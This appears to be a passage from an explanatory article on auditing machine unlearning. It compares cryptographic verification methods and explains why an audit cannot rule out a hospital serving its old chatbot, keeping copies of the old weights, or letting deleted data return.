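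| Two-party computation | No longer produces the content | The result | At least 56 GB of traffic for 7 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Applied the update | That the statement is true | Networks with four hidden neurons |

### What an audit can't rule out

Even a perfect audit covers only the model the hospital submitted, so the hospital could pass it and then serve patients from the old chatbot. The public register that Schnabl and colleagues propose is meant to let users verify that they are interacting with the audited model. But no audit can show that the hospital has deleted every copy of its old weights, because a copy on a disconnected disk leaves no trace in the new weights.

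Deleted data can also return to the model. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore require a new proof for every change to the model, so that the server can't secretly restore a deleted record. They don't solve the case where the same data returns under a new identifier, since another person might honestly have contributed an identical record. The hospital would face the same problem if it later trained its chatbot on a news archive that mentions the person. Each new training run would need another audit, which would give the hospital another chance to learn what is in the forget set.
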